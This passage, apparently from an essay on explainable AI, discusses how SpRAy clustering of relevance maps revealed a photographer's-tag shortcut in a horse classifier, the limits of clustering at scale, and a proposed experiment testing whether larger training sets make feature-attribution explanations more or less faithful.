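The maps highlighted the horse and rider in some groups of horse pictures and a photographer's tag near the edge in others. The tag was present in about a fifth of the horse pictures. When Lapuschkin and colleagues added it to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the picture a horse, confirming that it used the tag as a shortcut.

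With SpRAy, a user who doesn't know what to look for can check a handful of groups instead of thousands of maps. The tag was a fairly easy case, though, because it stayed in nearly the same place. If a shortcut appears in different parts of the picture, the maps that highlight it may not be similar enough to form a group. Position is even less informative in text, so a tester would have to compare the highlighted words or the model's internal features.

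Clustering also scales poorly, because ten million maps form 50 trillion pairs. A random sample of 10,000 maps has only 50 million pairs, but in the photograph example it would contain about 20 tagged horses, which could easily go unnoticed. Clustering one class at a time is better, because all 10,000 horse pictures fit into one run and 2,000 of them have the tag.

### Whether more training data makes explanations better

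A larger training set can change the model, and therefore the correct explanation. For example, blood sodium and chloride usually rise and fall together. If two networks are trained on a few thousand patients, one may rely mostly on sodium and the other mostly on chloride. Two networks trained on millions of patients may see enough exceptions to this pattern to learn the same rule. Their explanations would then agree more closely, but the explanation method would be no more accurate, because it could have described all four networks correctly.

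More data could also make explanations worse. A model trained on more examples can learn more exceptions and combinations of features, and one score per feature describes combined effects poorly. This problem could be greater in language models, which learn from far more varied data than a hospital table.

The experiments described so far don't settle which effect is larger. Zafar and colleagues found that the rankings often differed between classifiers with different random starting weights, but they didn't vary the amount of training data. Yuan and colleagues explained only one network, and Mersha and colleagues used tweets and film reviews, which differ in much more than size.

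A direct test would train one architecture on 1%, 10% and 100% of the same data, with five random seeds for each size. Each larger set should include the smaller ones, and every model should train for the same number of steps. Models trained on the smaller sets would then see each example more often, so the tester should also save earlier checkpoints and compare models with similar accuracy on new text.

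The explanations should cover inputs that all 15 models answer correctly, including some with planted evidence. The tester should then measure three kinds of difference separately:

| Comparison | What a difference means |
|---|---|
| Same model, explanation repeated | sampling error in the explanation method |
| Same data, different seed | models that learned different rules, plus sampling error |
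| Different amount of data, averaged over seeds | an effect of training-set size |

None of these comparisons measures faithfulness alone. To isolate it, the tester should use each model's scores to predict that model's output on new masked inputs, then compare the prediction errors across training-set sizes. As in the earlier test of text length, the tester must also check how much each model relies on the planted evidence.

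Fifteen full-length runs of the 8-billion-parameter model that Chang and colleagues trained on C4 would take about 26 days on 256 graphics cards. With a 1-billion-parameter version, they would take a little over three days. Tree models would be a sensible place to start, because TreeSHAP has no sampling error and a tester could train them on ten thousand to ten million rows. The results might not carry over to language models, but they would show whether explanations that give each feature one score become less accurate as a model learns from more data.
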